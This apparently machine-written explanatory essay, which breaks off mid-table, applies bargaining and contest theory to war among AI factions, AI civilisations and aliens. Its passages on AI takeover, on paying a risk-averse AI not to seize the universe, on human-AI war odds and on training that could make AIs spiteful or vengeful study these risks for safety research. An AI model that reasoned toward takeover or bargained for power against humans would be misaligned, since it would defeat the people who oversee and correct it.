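# Conflict among many AI and alien factions: why rivalry need not become total war

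## Factions, rivalry and the kinds of war

When several independent powers want different things and no authority can enforce a bargain between them, they may settle, deter one another, fight within limits or destroy one another. Political scientists study this problem in relations between states, and economists study it in contests over resources. Writers on artificial intelligence have extended it to powerful AI systems, to civilisations that such systems might one day run, and to alien civilisations, if any exist. No war between AI systems with goals of their own, or between the inhabitants of different planets, is known to have happened, so what we know about such wars comes from theory, human history and simulation.

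Political scientists call a setting *anarchy* when no authority can enforce agreements, even if the setting is orderly. States exist in anarchy, and on any given day most are at peace with most others.

### Who the rivals are

A *faction* is a group or system that acts as one agent, has its own goals and can fight for them. A state at war usually qualifies. A market does not, because it has no goals, and a protest movement with no means of fighting does not either.

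Software makes factions harder to count. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can copy a trained AI system cheaply. One costly training run may therefore yield millions of running instances. A million copies that pursue one goal on one plan are a single faction, but they could be a great many factions if each serves a different owner. Even AI agents that do exactly what their owners want can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

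Such factions might meet in three settings. In the first, several powerful AI systems share a planet. They would depend on the same power grids and networks, could reach one another in a fraction of a second, and would have humans living among them. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle, though those agents work for people and are not factions. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper comparing worlds with several powerful AIs to worlds with one, suggests that worlds with several tend to be safer, but that judgement depends heavily on how the AIs would treat each other.

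The factions might instead be AI civilisations descended from one origin. A civilisation might send self-copying probes to many stars, and the colonies' goals might drift apart over thousands of years. The colonies would inherit a common language and some record of how each other's ancestors thought. But a message to a colony ten light years away would take ten years to arrive, and the answer another ten.

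Civilisations that arose separately lack even that inheritance. They have never seen each other fight or keep a promise. The "dark forest" idea, that civilisations hide and destroy any others they detect, is about this situation.

### Goals that differ and goals that are opposed

Two factions with differing goals can be rivals without wishing each other harm. If one wants to fill a star system with factories and the other wants to fill it with gardens, they compete for the same matter and energy. Goals are *opposed* when one faction values the other's loss for its own sake.

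Suppose two equally strong factions want the same 100 units of matter. They can divide it evenly in peace, or fight a war that destroys 40 units and leaves the remaining 60 to the winner. The table gives the value of each option to each faction, with the value of war averaged over victory and defeat.

| What each faction values | Peaceful split | War | What both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own holdings | 50 | 30 | Peace |
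| Its own holdings, minus half the rival's | 25 | 15 | Peace |
| Its own holdings, minus all the rival's | 0 | 0 | Neither; peace gains them nothing |
| Its own holdings, minus twice the rival's | −50 | −30 | War |

If each faction puts weight *s* on its rival's loss, peace is better than war for each by 20 × (1 − *s*). Mild spite therefore shrinks the gain from peace without removing it. The gain disappears when the factions care as much about their rival's losses as about their own gains (*s* = 1), and beyond that point both would prefer to see the matter destroyed.

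Game theorists call an interaction *constant-sum* when the players' gains always add up to the same total, and *variable-sum* when the total depends on what the players do. The economist Thomas Schelling put most wars in the variable-sum class. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats completely opposed interests as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war". For Schelling, "winning" means gaining by one's own values, and a faction can often do that by avoiding damage that both sides would suffer. The point is easy to miss. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister and once a leading Marxist economist, who admitted that he had not understood that variable-sum conflict could exist until he read the book. Strachey knew that enemies could have common interests,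 but had thought those interests were separable from the conflict.

Two sides in a border dispute have both opposed and shared interests. Every metre one side gains, the other loses, but both lose if they wreck the land while deciding where to draw the border.

Threats also stop working when two sides' goals are completely opposed. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observes that coercion requires a bargain in which the victim does better by complying. If each side most enjoyed the other's pain, they would keep hurting each other. It is an open question whether AI systems would develop such goals. Hammond and colleagues list competition during training and selection as one thing that could give AI agents undesirable dispositions, so spite may not be unique to humans.

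### Chances, gains and stable choices

The averages in the table are *expected utilities*. A utility is a number for how much a faction values an outcome, and the expected utility of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The table assumes that every unit of matter is equally valuable, and a different assumption can change a faction's choice. A faction that needs 55 units for its only project, and has no use for less, would turn down a certain 50 for an even chance of 60, even if it hated no one. A faction that dislikes risk is more inclined to take the certain amount, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) counts risk aversion among the reasons adversaries have to settle.

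A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from war to an even split is a Pareto improvement for two factions that care only about their own holdings. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) uses a similar idea to define conflict as costly when there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) By that definition, a war between two perfectly spiteful factions is not costly, however many resources it consumes.

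To work out expected utilities, a faction needs to know its chance of winning. Economists usually calculate this with a *contest formula*. In the simplest version, which *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) uses for most of its analysis, a faction's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the total strength of those fighting. A faction of strength 60 beats a faction of strength 40 six times in ten. The formula works for any number of sides, so factions of strength 50, 30 and 20 have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the weakest stays out, the ratio between the other two is still five to three, and their chances become 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. This assumes that the outcome between two factions depends only on their own weapons, which is no longer true if the third faction lends one of them a base.

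The general version raises each strength *S* to a power *m*, which measures how decisive an advantage in strength is:

chance that faction *i* wins = *S*ᵢᵐ ÷ (*S*₁ᵐ + *S*₂ᵐ + … + *S*ₙᵐ)

A faction twice as strong as its only rival wins 67 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 80 per cent when *m* is 2 and 94 per cent when *m* is 4. Economists usually keep *m* at 1 or below because the mathematics is then easier to work with. Such low values give weak factions better odds than higher values would. A faction with one per cent of the total strength has a one per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, but only about one chance in ten thousand when *m* is 2. Nobody knows the right value for a war between machine factions.

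Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the ratio form with a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths. Under the ratio form with *m* at 1, a side with strength 2 has a 67 per cent chance of beating a side with strength 1, while 102 against 101 is close to a coin toss. Under the difference form, the stronger side has the same chance in both cases. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version that favours one side, typically the defender, when strengths are equal, and another that allows for a draw, in which the fighting leaves the parties where they stood.

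Hirshleifer notes that the result can represent either a probability of victory or a share of the prize. These are very different for a faction that cares about surviving. A guaranteed 30 per cent share and a 30 per cent chance of everything have the same average, but a faction that takes the gamble will probably end up with nothing and may cease to exist.

The formula matters even when nobody fights. As Skaperdas and Vaidya point out, what would happen in a war shapes the terms of a peaceful settlement, so each side has a reason to arm. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no faction gains by changing only its own. Suppose two factions compete for a prize worth 100, and each spends its own resources on strength. If each spends 1, each has an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 49. But if one spends 9 while the other still spends 1, it has a 90% chance of winning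 and expects 81. In equilibrium, both spend 25 and each expects only 25. Going back to spending 1 each would be a Pareto improvement, but they cannot stay there unless something stops each from spending more. So even clever factions may fail to reach an outcome that they all prefer.

### Limited war, total war and annihilation

In a *limited war*, the sides restrict their means, targets or aims. In a *total war*, they fight with all available means and observe no limits. *Annihilation* is the permanent elimination of a faction as an agent. It is an outcome that can follow from many kinds of fighting, or from none.

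Scholars have criticized the standard definitions of limited and total war. The political scientist Robert Osgood, the best-known theorist of limited war, wrote in 1957 that its combatants do not demand the utmost effort they are capable of. RealClearHistory's *Debunking Myths About and Defining 'Limited War'* (2022) objects that this gives no usable account of "effort". An article in Military Strategy Magazine also criticizes Osgood's definition of total war, partly because it confines total war to the twentieth century.

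In the encyclopedia article *Limited War*, Osgood calls limited war a matter of both degree and perspective. The Korean War of 1950–53 was limited for the Americans and the Chinese but virtually total for the two Korean regimes, whose existence was at stake. A civil war may be fought with modest means for control of the whole government. Osgood considers even the two world wars significantly limited. Total war is therefore best understood as the far end of a scale that real wars approach.

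A war can be total without ending in annihilation. Japan fought a war about as close to total as any, surrendered in 1945, and regained its sovereignty in 1952 after years of occupation. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Occupied Japan would meet that definition, but it would not count as annihilated because the loss was temporary.

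The kingdom of Hanover, by contrast, permanently lost its statehood. It sided with Austria in the war of 1866, which Osgood's article gives as an example of a quick, limited Prussian victory. Austria survived its defeat, but Prussia annexed Hanover. A state may even be eliminated without a battle. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that states caught between two rivals are especially likely to be coerced out of existence. Nearly half the states on the map in 1816 have since disappeared, as Fazal's *State Death* notes, though violent takeovers have become rare since 1945. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, finds that states that win their conflicts do not survive longer.

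An AI faction is hard to eliminate permanently, because a hidden backup could restart years after rivals had seized every machine the faction once ran on. But rivals could eliminate it without destroying anything if they rewrote its goals in every copy.

### Two intuitions about intelligent rivals

People new to the subject often expect very intelligent rivals to see war as a waste and stop fighting. *Insights from Dath Ilan* (Udell, 2022) makes this case by comparing two works of fiction. In stories by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and co-authors, the people of an invented world called dath ilan find war baffling. They can't see how intelligent parties could fail to notice that all of them would do better to sign enforceable treaties and divide up whatever the fighting would have used up or destroyed.

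Udell contrasts dath ilan with *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, a 1999 computer game in which ideological factions settle a new planet. As their technology nears the creation of a superintelligence that could make everything better, the factions attack each other with antimatter bombs, because whoever gets there first will have outsized influence over its values. Udell bets that dath ilan would arrange matters so that no group had a reason to race. The total to be shared is about to grow enormously, so contracts settled beforehand could give everyone more without anyone having to convert or conquer the others first. Factions that fundamentally reject one another's morality can still bargain, and Udell thinks this takes intelligence not far above the human average.

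The opposite expectation, also based on self-interest, is that smart rivals would fight until one remained. A rival left alive can attack later, and each victory may add the loser's resources to the winner's, so a faction that sits out the early wars may face a larger enemy in the next one. The "AGI battle royale" argument applies this reasoning to several AGIs on one planet. The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly show that a party that cares enough about the future may choose war over a settlement that is better in the short run, even when both sides have all the relevant information, because winning permanently changes the balance of power.

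The contest formula helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose ten equally strong factions share 100 units, and a war to the last survivor would destroy half. Each faction would have a one-in-ten chance of ending up with 50 units, an expected 5, while an equal division would give it a certain 10. If every unit is worth the same to a faction, the division is twice as good, as Udell would expect. But Udell assumes that treaties are enforceable, and under anarchy there is by definition no one to enforce them. A faction that expects the division to collapse cannot count on its 10 units, so it has to compare fighting now with fighting later, perhaps against a stronger opponent.

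## The settlement two factions can both prefer to war

Udell's peaceful people rely on enforceable treaties to divide what a war would destroy, but a deal that both sides prefer to war can exist even without enforcement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) presents a simple model of such deals, and much of the later work on war starts from it, including work on war with AI.

Suppose factions A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p* and B takes everything otherwise. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, win or lose. A's expected value for war is then

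*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − cA = *p* − cA

and B's is 1 − *p* − cB. A will accept any share larger than *p* − cA. B keeps whatever A does not get, so B will agree to any share for A smaller than *p* + cB. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − cA and *p* + cB. This interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width, cA + cB, is the total cost of the war.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war would inflict losses of 0.1 on A and 0.15 on B. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize. An even split would give A only what it expects from fighting, even though the split might look fair to an outsider.

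Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the prize. Damage worth 10 units is a tenth of a prize worth 100, but only a hundred-thousandth of a prize worth a million. Factions fighting over a galaxy might therefore have a bargaining range that is only a tiny fraction of the prize. The range would still exist, but a slight disagreement about the odds could close it. If each side is optimistic about its own chances, and their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than their combined costs, cA + cB, no division will satisfy both.

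### What the result needs

A and B each compare the deal with war by their own values, so the derivation doesn't require goodwill or similarity between them, or any comparison of A's satisfaction with B's. An AI that wants computing power and an alien species that wants warm oceans could have a bargaining range even if neither understood the other's goals.

The result holds only if the sides can divide the prize finely, neither side enjoys risk, and there is a true probability of victory. Fearon points out that rational sides know there is only one such probability, so they know some acceptable deal exists even when they disagree about where it lies. To reach and keep that deal, they need to roughly agree on the odds and trust each other's promises. There must also be only two sides, because a third might do better if the deal fails.

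Fearon used the model to show that several familiar explanations of war leave out a step. Some people blame anarchy, or say that wars happen when both sides expect to gain more than they lose. In the example both sides do expect to gain from war, but their expected payoffs add up to only 0.75, while peace leaves 1 to share. Others say that a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong, but they don't explain why the rival, which has every reason to avoid a war while it is weak, doesn't offer concessions to prevent one. Explanations that blame miscalculation of an enemy's strength or will to fight come closer, but Fearon thinks they are incomplete because the two sides could tell each other what they know.

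Fearon accepts three explanations for war. A side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The sides may face a *commitment problem*, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal. Or the prize may be indivisible, which Fearon finds the least convincing explanation.

### Factions that like to gamble

Fearon thinks most human leaders would prefer a guaranteed half of the prize to an even chance of all or nothing, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. A leader who loved risk would be like a compulsive gambler, accepting bet after bet until the state was gone. An AI or alien faction might not be as cautious as most human leaders.

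Suppose A values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the prize is worth only a quarte​r as much to A as the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A, because it gives A everything or nothing, and squaring 1 or 0 changes neither. A therefore needs at least 0.707 of the prize to accept a settlement, since 0.707² is about 0.5. B will concede up to 0.75, so a narrow range of settlements is still acceptable to both. If B's losses from war fall from 0.15 to 0.1, B will concede no more than 0.7, and no settlement is acceptable to both.

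Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the factions can still reach an agreement both prefer to war, by holding a lottery for the whole prize with the same odds as the war. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, which it values at 0.6, compared with 0.5 for war. B would have a 40 per cent chance, which it values at 0.4, compared with 0.3 for war. Even a faction that likes risk would prefer this lottery, because it offers the same gamble without the losses from fighting. Any lottery that gives A between a 50 and a 70 per cent chance would suit both.

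The problem with a lottery is that the loser has a reason to fight after the draw, and both sides know this beforehand. The loser gets nothing, while war is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A division between two risk-neutral factions is more stable. If B holds 0.4 of the prize, it has no reason to attack for an expected 0.3, at least while the odds stay the same. War does not depend on a promise from the loser either, because in Powell's model it eliminates the loser. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties legal costs only if the loser cannot go to court afterward.

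Risk aversion has the opposite effect, reducing the payment needed for peace. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. If it instead values a wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1 however rich the AI becomes, about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will pay. The settlement still depends on trust, because no sum would be enough if the AI thought payment less likely than victory.

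### Prizes that nobody can split

If A must get all of the prize or none of it, neither outcome lies between 0.5 and 0.75. One of Fearon's examples is the Spanish throne, which only one of the rival candidates could hold. The dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Usually the sides have something else to trade. In the original example, A could take the whole prize in exchange for other goods worth between 0.25 and 0.5 of the prize's value. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among their families. Fearon doubts that anyone proposed alternating kings of Spain, which would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Two AI factions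 that wanted the same computer could take turns using it, switching every second, and might not have such conventions.

Powell argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. A lottery with the same odds as war gives A an expected 0.6 and B an expected 0.4, while war would give them 0.5 and 0.25. Clifton and colleagues use the example of a holy site that two countries agree to allocate at random. After the draw, the loser has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result. Powell therefore treats both indivisible prizes and love of risk as commitment problems, which leaves two of Fearon's three explanations. I think Powell is right about the logic, but it still matters in practice whether a prize is easy to divide, because a division can leave neither side with anything to gain by attacking, while a lottery always leaves a loser who might gain from it.

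### When war is not a waste to the fighters

Clifton and colleagues extend Fearon's list to AGIs, separating conflict that is costly to the AGIs from conflict that is not. For costly conflict between rational agents, the main causes they give are private information, commitment problems and miscoordination, which is not on Fearon's list. Suppose A binds itself to refuse any share below 0.7 of the prize, while B binds itself to concede no more than 0.55, keeping at least 0.45. Each demand is inside the bargaining range, but together they add up to 1.15 of the prize, so the two factions will fight if they always keep their word. A greater ability to make commitments does not prevent this and could make it more common.

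Powell is wary of explaining war as a coordination failure, because a theory would have to explain why the sides end up in a violent equilibrium when a peaceful one is available and better for everyone. Clifton and colleagues also think such an outcome unlikely, but they point out that rational agents need not be in equilibrium at all. Each may have to commit while guessing what the other has committed to.

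Clifton and colleagues give two examples of conflict that is not costly. A purely spiteful agent acts to minimise its rival's success. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its own preferred settlement. They call such cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and treat them as the extremes of a spectrum. Milder spite or unforgivingness can still contribute to war by shrinking the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

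The original example shows how large this effect is. A spiteful faction subtracts some multiple of its rival's payoff from its own, so it counts the rival's losses from war as a gain.

| Weight on the rival's payoff | Shares for A that both prefer to war, if only B is spiteful | The same, if both are spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
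| 1 | 0.50 to 0.63 | None |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.58 | None |

If only B is spiteful, the range of settlements both prefer to war narrows but stays open unless A is very weak. B can usually hurt A almost as much by driving a hard bargain as by fighting, and it avoids its own losses from war. But suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of winning and war would reduce its payoff by 0.2. A would rather surrender everything than fight. If B subtracts twice A's payoff from its own, however, it values war at 1.1 and A's complete surrender at only 1, so no offer from A would stop the attack.

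In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is very common. They describe several ways training could produce similar motives in AIs. If developers select the agent with the highest score relative to its rivals, an agent that gives up one point to take three from its closest competitor may be selected. An AI could also learn vengefulness from human examples, or learn that a reputation for spite makes others give way. If AIs learn to threaten harsh punishments that they never have to carry out in training, training won't weed out excessive harshness.

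These arguments rest on theory and on comparisons with human evolution, so they don't show how often spite would appear. But they suggest that vengeful AIs are a more realistic worry than AIs that hate everyone. Macé and colleagues propose scoring agents on their absolute performance, which would remove one of the pressures toward spite.

### Would AIs usually compromise?

In an April 2024 discussion under a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the costs of war restrain powerful groups more than morality does. Simple economic models rarely predict that war will be the norm, even though they assume that strangers care nothing for each other. Barnett added that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming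 far more capable. People who expect AIs to behave differently usually point to the AIs' alien values or superior power, but Barnett said the models already allow for both.

The bargaining model supports Barnett on values, except where goals are strongly opposed, but it is less reassuring about power. A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war exists however lopsided the odds are, but it shifts in favour of the stronger side. Suppose A and B each held half of the prize before they met, A would win a war nine times in ten, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 5 per cent of the prize. A will then accept no less than 85 per cent of the prize, so B must give up at least 70 per cent of what it had to avoid war.

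A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this point to humans and an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them. In the paper's model, the AI will agree to leave people better off than they were before AI only if they can do it enough damage. That damage, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, must exceed the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before. As the AI becomes more productive, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction.

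The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to Barnett's argument on different grounds. After looking into the game theory of war, Wei Dai had the impression that economists "are still pretty confused about war". The simplest model predicts settlement, but wars happen anyway, and there is no consensus on which more complex model explains them. Many models that depart from the simplest one do predict war, so Wei Dai suggested that war might even be the default among agents that care only about outcomes.

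The research partly supports this reply. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Powell thinks models based on private information get even the Second World War wrong, because Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. But an unsettled theory of war predicts how often AIs would fight no better than it predicts how often they would compromise. Barnett answered that war between humans and AIs was plausible, perhaps more than 10 per cent likely, but not the default. Humans are often irrational too, and most of them are not at war at any given time.

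That record comes from rivals who have fought each other many times and have some idea of each other's strength. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs of roughly equal power and finds no strong reason in it to expect peace, because the two may disagree about the odds and distrust each other's promises. In Wei Dai's example of such a disagreement, the AIs put their chance of victory at 99 per cent and the humans put their own at 50. There would then be a deal both sides preferred to war only if their combined losses from fighting would exceed 49 per cent of everything at stake.

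## Hidden strength and the value of proving it

A rational faction may knowingly risk a war if it cannot tell how strong its rival is. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar show this by adding private information to Fearon's model. Suppose A holds the whole prize and can make B one offer before B decides whether to fight for a share. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not. A strong B has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, a weak B has a 0.3 chance, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, so A's two sensible offers are 0.5 and 0.2.

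| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | B accepts, A keeps 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.3 | 0.55 |

If the chance that B is strong is *q*, the low offer is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* to A, or 0.8 − 0.5*q*. That is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below 0.6. When *q* is 0.5, A accepts a 50 per cent chance of war to gain an extra 0.05 on average. Political scientists call this the *risk-return trade-off*.

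The general formula for the threshold is

(*p*strong − *p*weak) ÷ (*p*strong − *p*weak + cA + cB)

so A gambles more readily when war is cheap. If the factions are fighting over a galaxy and the war would cost them only a thousandth of the prize between them, A will make the low offer unless it is more than 99.7 per cent sure that B is strong.

The political scientists Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay object that the rules of the model make this war unavoidable. Once B has rejected 0.2, A knows that B is strong and would rather give it 0.5 than fight for an expected 0.3. With a hotline, A could call back with a better offer and prevent the war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a hotline that always worked would also remove B's threat, because A would have no reason to concede anything if B could never fight while A kept talking.

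A may also keep gambling after B refuses an offer. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning, with the same costs as before. A's best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A can make one more offer, A's best offer is 0.4, which the strongest B will also refuse. But Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that when A does not have all the bargaining power, there can be several equilibria, and in some of them nobody takes the risk.

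The two sides can agree on the odds and still end up at war. Fearon shows that A may gamble in the same way when it is unsure how much B minds the losses from fighting. An AI faction with backups of everything it values might hardly care about damage that would ruin another faction, and a rival might not be able to tell whether it had those backups.

### Claims, signals and secret weapons

A learns nothing if B just says it is strong, because a weak B would lose nothing by saying the same and might raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5. A therefore makes the offer it would have made anyway. On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it would fight. Their foreign secretary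 had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

A signal is more convincing if a weak faction would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Mobilisation is informative partly because it might start a war, which a weak faction has more reason to fear. So B may have to make war more likely to prove its strength, and sometimes only fighting will convince a rival.

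Demonstrating a secret weapon can also destroy its value. Suppose B is strong only because it has found a flaw in the software that runs A's defences. If B demonstrates the flaw, A will repair it, and B's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. A would then offer B only 0.2, while fighting without revealing the flaw is worth 0.5 to B. So B keeps quiet, and A cannot tell it apart from a weak faction.

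Fearon thinks something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan could not expect Russia to believe a simple claim of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

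The United States faced the same choice in the 1960s, when it became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States kept this ability secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover even some of that ability. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, finds that states are more likely to show a secret capability if they could duplicate it.

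Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that both strong and weak states may hide their true strength because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong military strategy. The military gain from secrecy can outweigh the diplomatic gain from openness. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* uses a similar model to show that a strong state may even pretend to be weak during negotiations, giving up a better deal to gain surprise if war comes.

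### When silence gives weakness away

A faction can reveal some kinds of strength without losing them. Suppose B's advantage is a large fleet, and A will give B a share equal to its proven chance of winning. A strong B that shows its fleet gets a share of 0.6, more than the 0.5 it expects from war. Every strong B would therefore show its fleet, and A could conclude that a B with nothing to show is weak. If there are many levels of strength, the strongest factions reveal theirs first. That lowers A's estimate of the rest, so the next strongest reveal theirs too, until only the weakest stay silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained it in 1981 for cases such as sellers who know the quality of their goods.

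The argument works only if B gains something by proving its strength. In the opening example, A keeps everything that peace saves, so a strong B gets 0.5 whether it proves its strength or fights. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games like this, in which the uninformed side, if it learned everything, would leave the other side with only the least it would accept. Such games can have several equilibria, and in some of them the informed side is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

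A faction can also lose more by providing proof than it gains. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that costs stop company managers from disclosing only if disclosure would leave some of them worse off than if investors assumed the worst. A smaller loss can deter a strong faction because it can fight instead. If A gives it 0.6 for proof and war is worth 0.5, proof is not worth providing if the faction loses more than 0.1 by doing so.

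A third difficulty is that A may not know whether B can prove anything. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is strong. If no proof is possible, A makes the safe offer of 0.5 and there is no war. Now suppose half of all strong factions can prove their strength, and do so for a small reward. Out of every 100 possible Bs, 35 prove their strength, while 35 strong ones and 30 weak ones stay silent. Only 54 per cent of the silent ones are strong, which is below the 60 per cent threshold, so A offers them 0.2. The strong ones reject this, and the chance of war rises from zero to 35 per cent. Clifton and colleagues similarly warn that small improvements in AGIs' ability to disclose information could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

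Complete unravelling can also hurt. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. An attacker who cannot tell which defender it faces does best with a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Suppose the defender also has an AI adviser that wants to help and can publicly prove the defender's strength. The adviser will always do so when the defender is strong, and the defender then escapes attack and gets 3. But the attacker can now infer from silence that the defender is weak, so it launches a major attack and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, and it would be better off if the adviser could commit beforehand to saying nothing. The two sides in this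 game cannot bargain, however, whereas in the fleet example a weak B that has been found out still gets 0.3 without a fight.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Sometimes B cannot show its strength without also revealing a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model by giving B a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack either without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors who assessed B's army would also find the weak point. If B would lose 0.15 from a successful sneak attack, a strong B that let the inspectors in would end up with 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, which is less than it would get by fighting.

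If B could show its army and hide the weak point, unravelling would work again. But AI factions might have to prove their strength by sharing source code or a neural network's parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a network may have no clean boundary between the parts a rival needs to see and the parts the rival could exploit.

Their solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each faction submits a program that can read the other's program and respond to it. B's program in effect commits B to revealing its code if A reveals its own, gives B the agreed share and does not exploit the weak point. If A's program does not make a matching commitment, B reveals nothing and punishes A, for example by going to war. The factions could agree that B gets 0.6 if its code shows that it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A weak B cannot pretend to be strong, because it has to reveal its true strength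 to get anything.

At even odds, those shares would leave A with an average of 0.55, the same as it expected from the low offer. A would probably hold out for more, and B could give it more, because a strong B will accept anything above 0.5 and a weak B anything above 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional disclosure, any number of factions can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. The theorem does not single out one of these outcomes, so the factions could still fail to coordinate.

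Letting A see B's code also creates a practical problem, because A may be able to read B's secrets and then refuse the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what the programs had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. Both sides would have to trust the box, and each would have to show that the code inside was the same code that controlled its forces.

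*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that sharing source code may be impractical and that different systems' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their own framework an idealised standard, which neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet when they wrote. Clifton and colleagues add that if AIs are advancing quickly, one that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

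### Simulating the war instead

Factions that can trust a neutral machine with their secrets might let it simulate the war. In a discussion under Udell's essay on dath ilan, one commenter proposed that two rivals, A and B, first sign a treaty saying who pays what after each possible result, and only then run the simulation. The treaty has to come first because if the simulation showed that B had an even chance of winning, A might guess that B had a secret weapon, search for it and refuse to pay. Under the treaty, A finds out about the weapon only after it has agreed to pay for losing to it. The commenter argued that both sides should accept, because they would get the results of a real war without the destruction.

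Another commenter replied with a game between two sides, A and B, in which A does not always accept arbitration by simulation. The loser of a war gives the winner 20 units, and the fighting also destroys 2 of the winner's units and 10 of the loser's. A is sure to win unless B has a secret exploit, which would give B a 50 per cent chance of winning. The probability that B has an exploit is also 50 per cent. B can attack at once, surrender the 20 units or propose arbitration. If B proposes arbitration, A can accept, fight immediately, or spend 3 units on a search that removes any exploit and then fight. The table gives A's payoffs if B always proposes arbitration.

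| A's response | B has no exploit | B has an exploit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Fight immediately | 18 | −6 | 6 |
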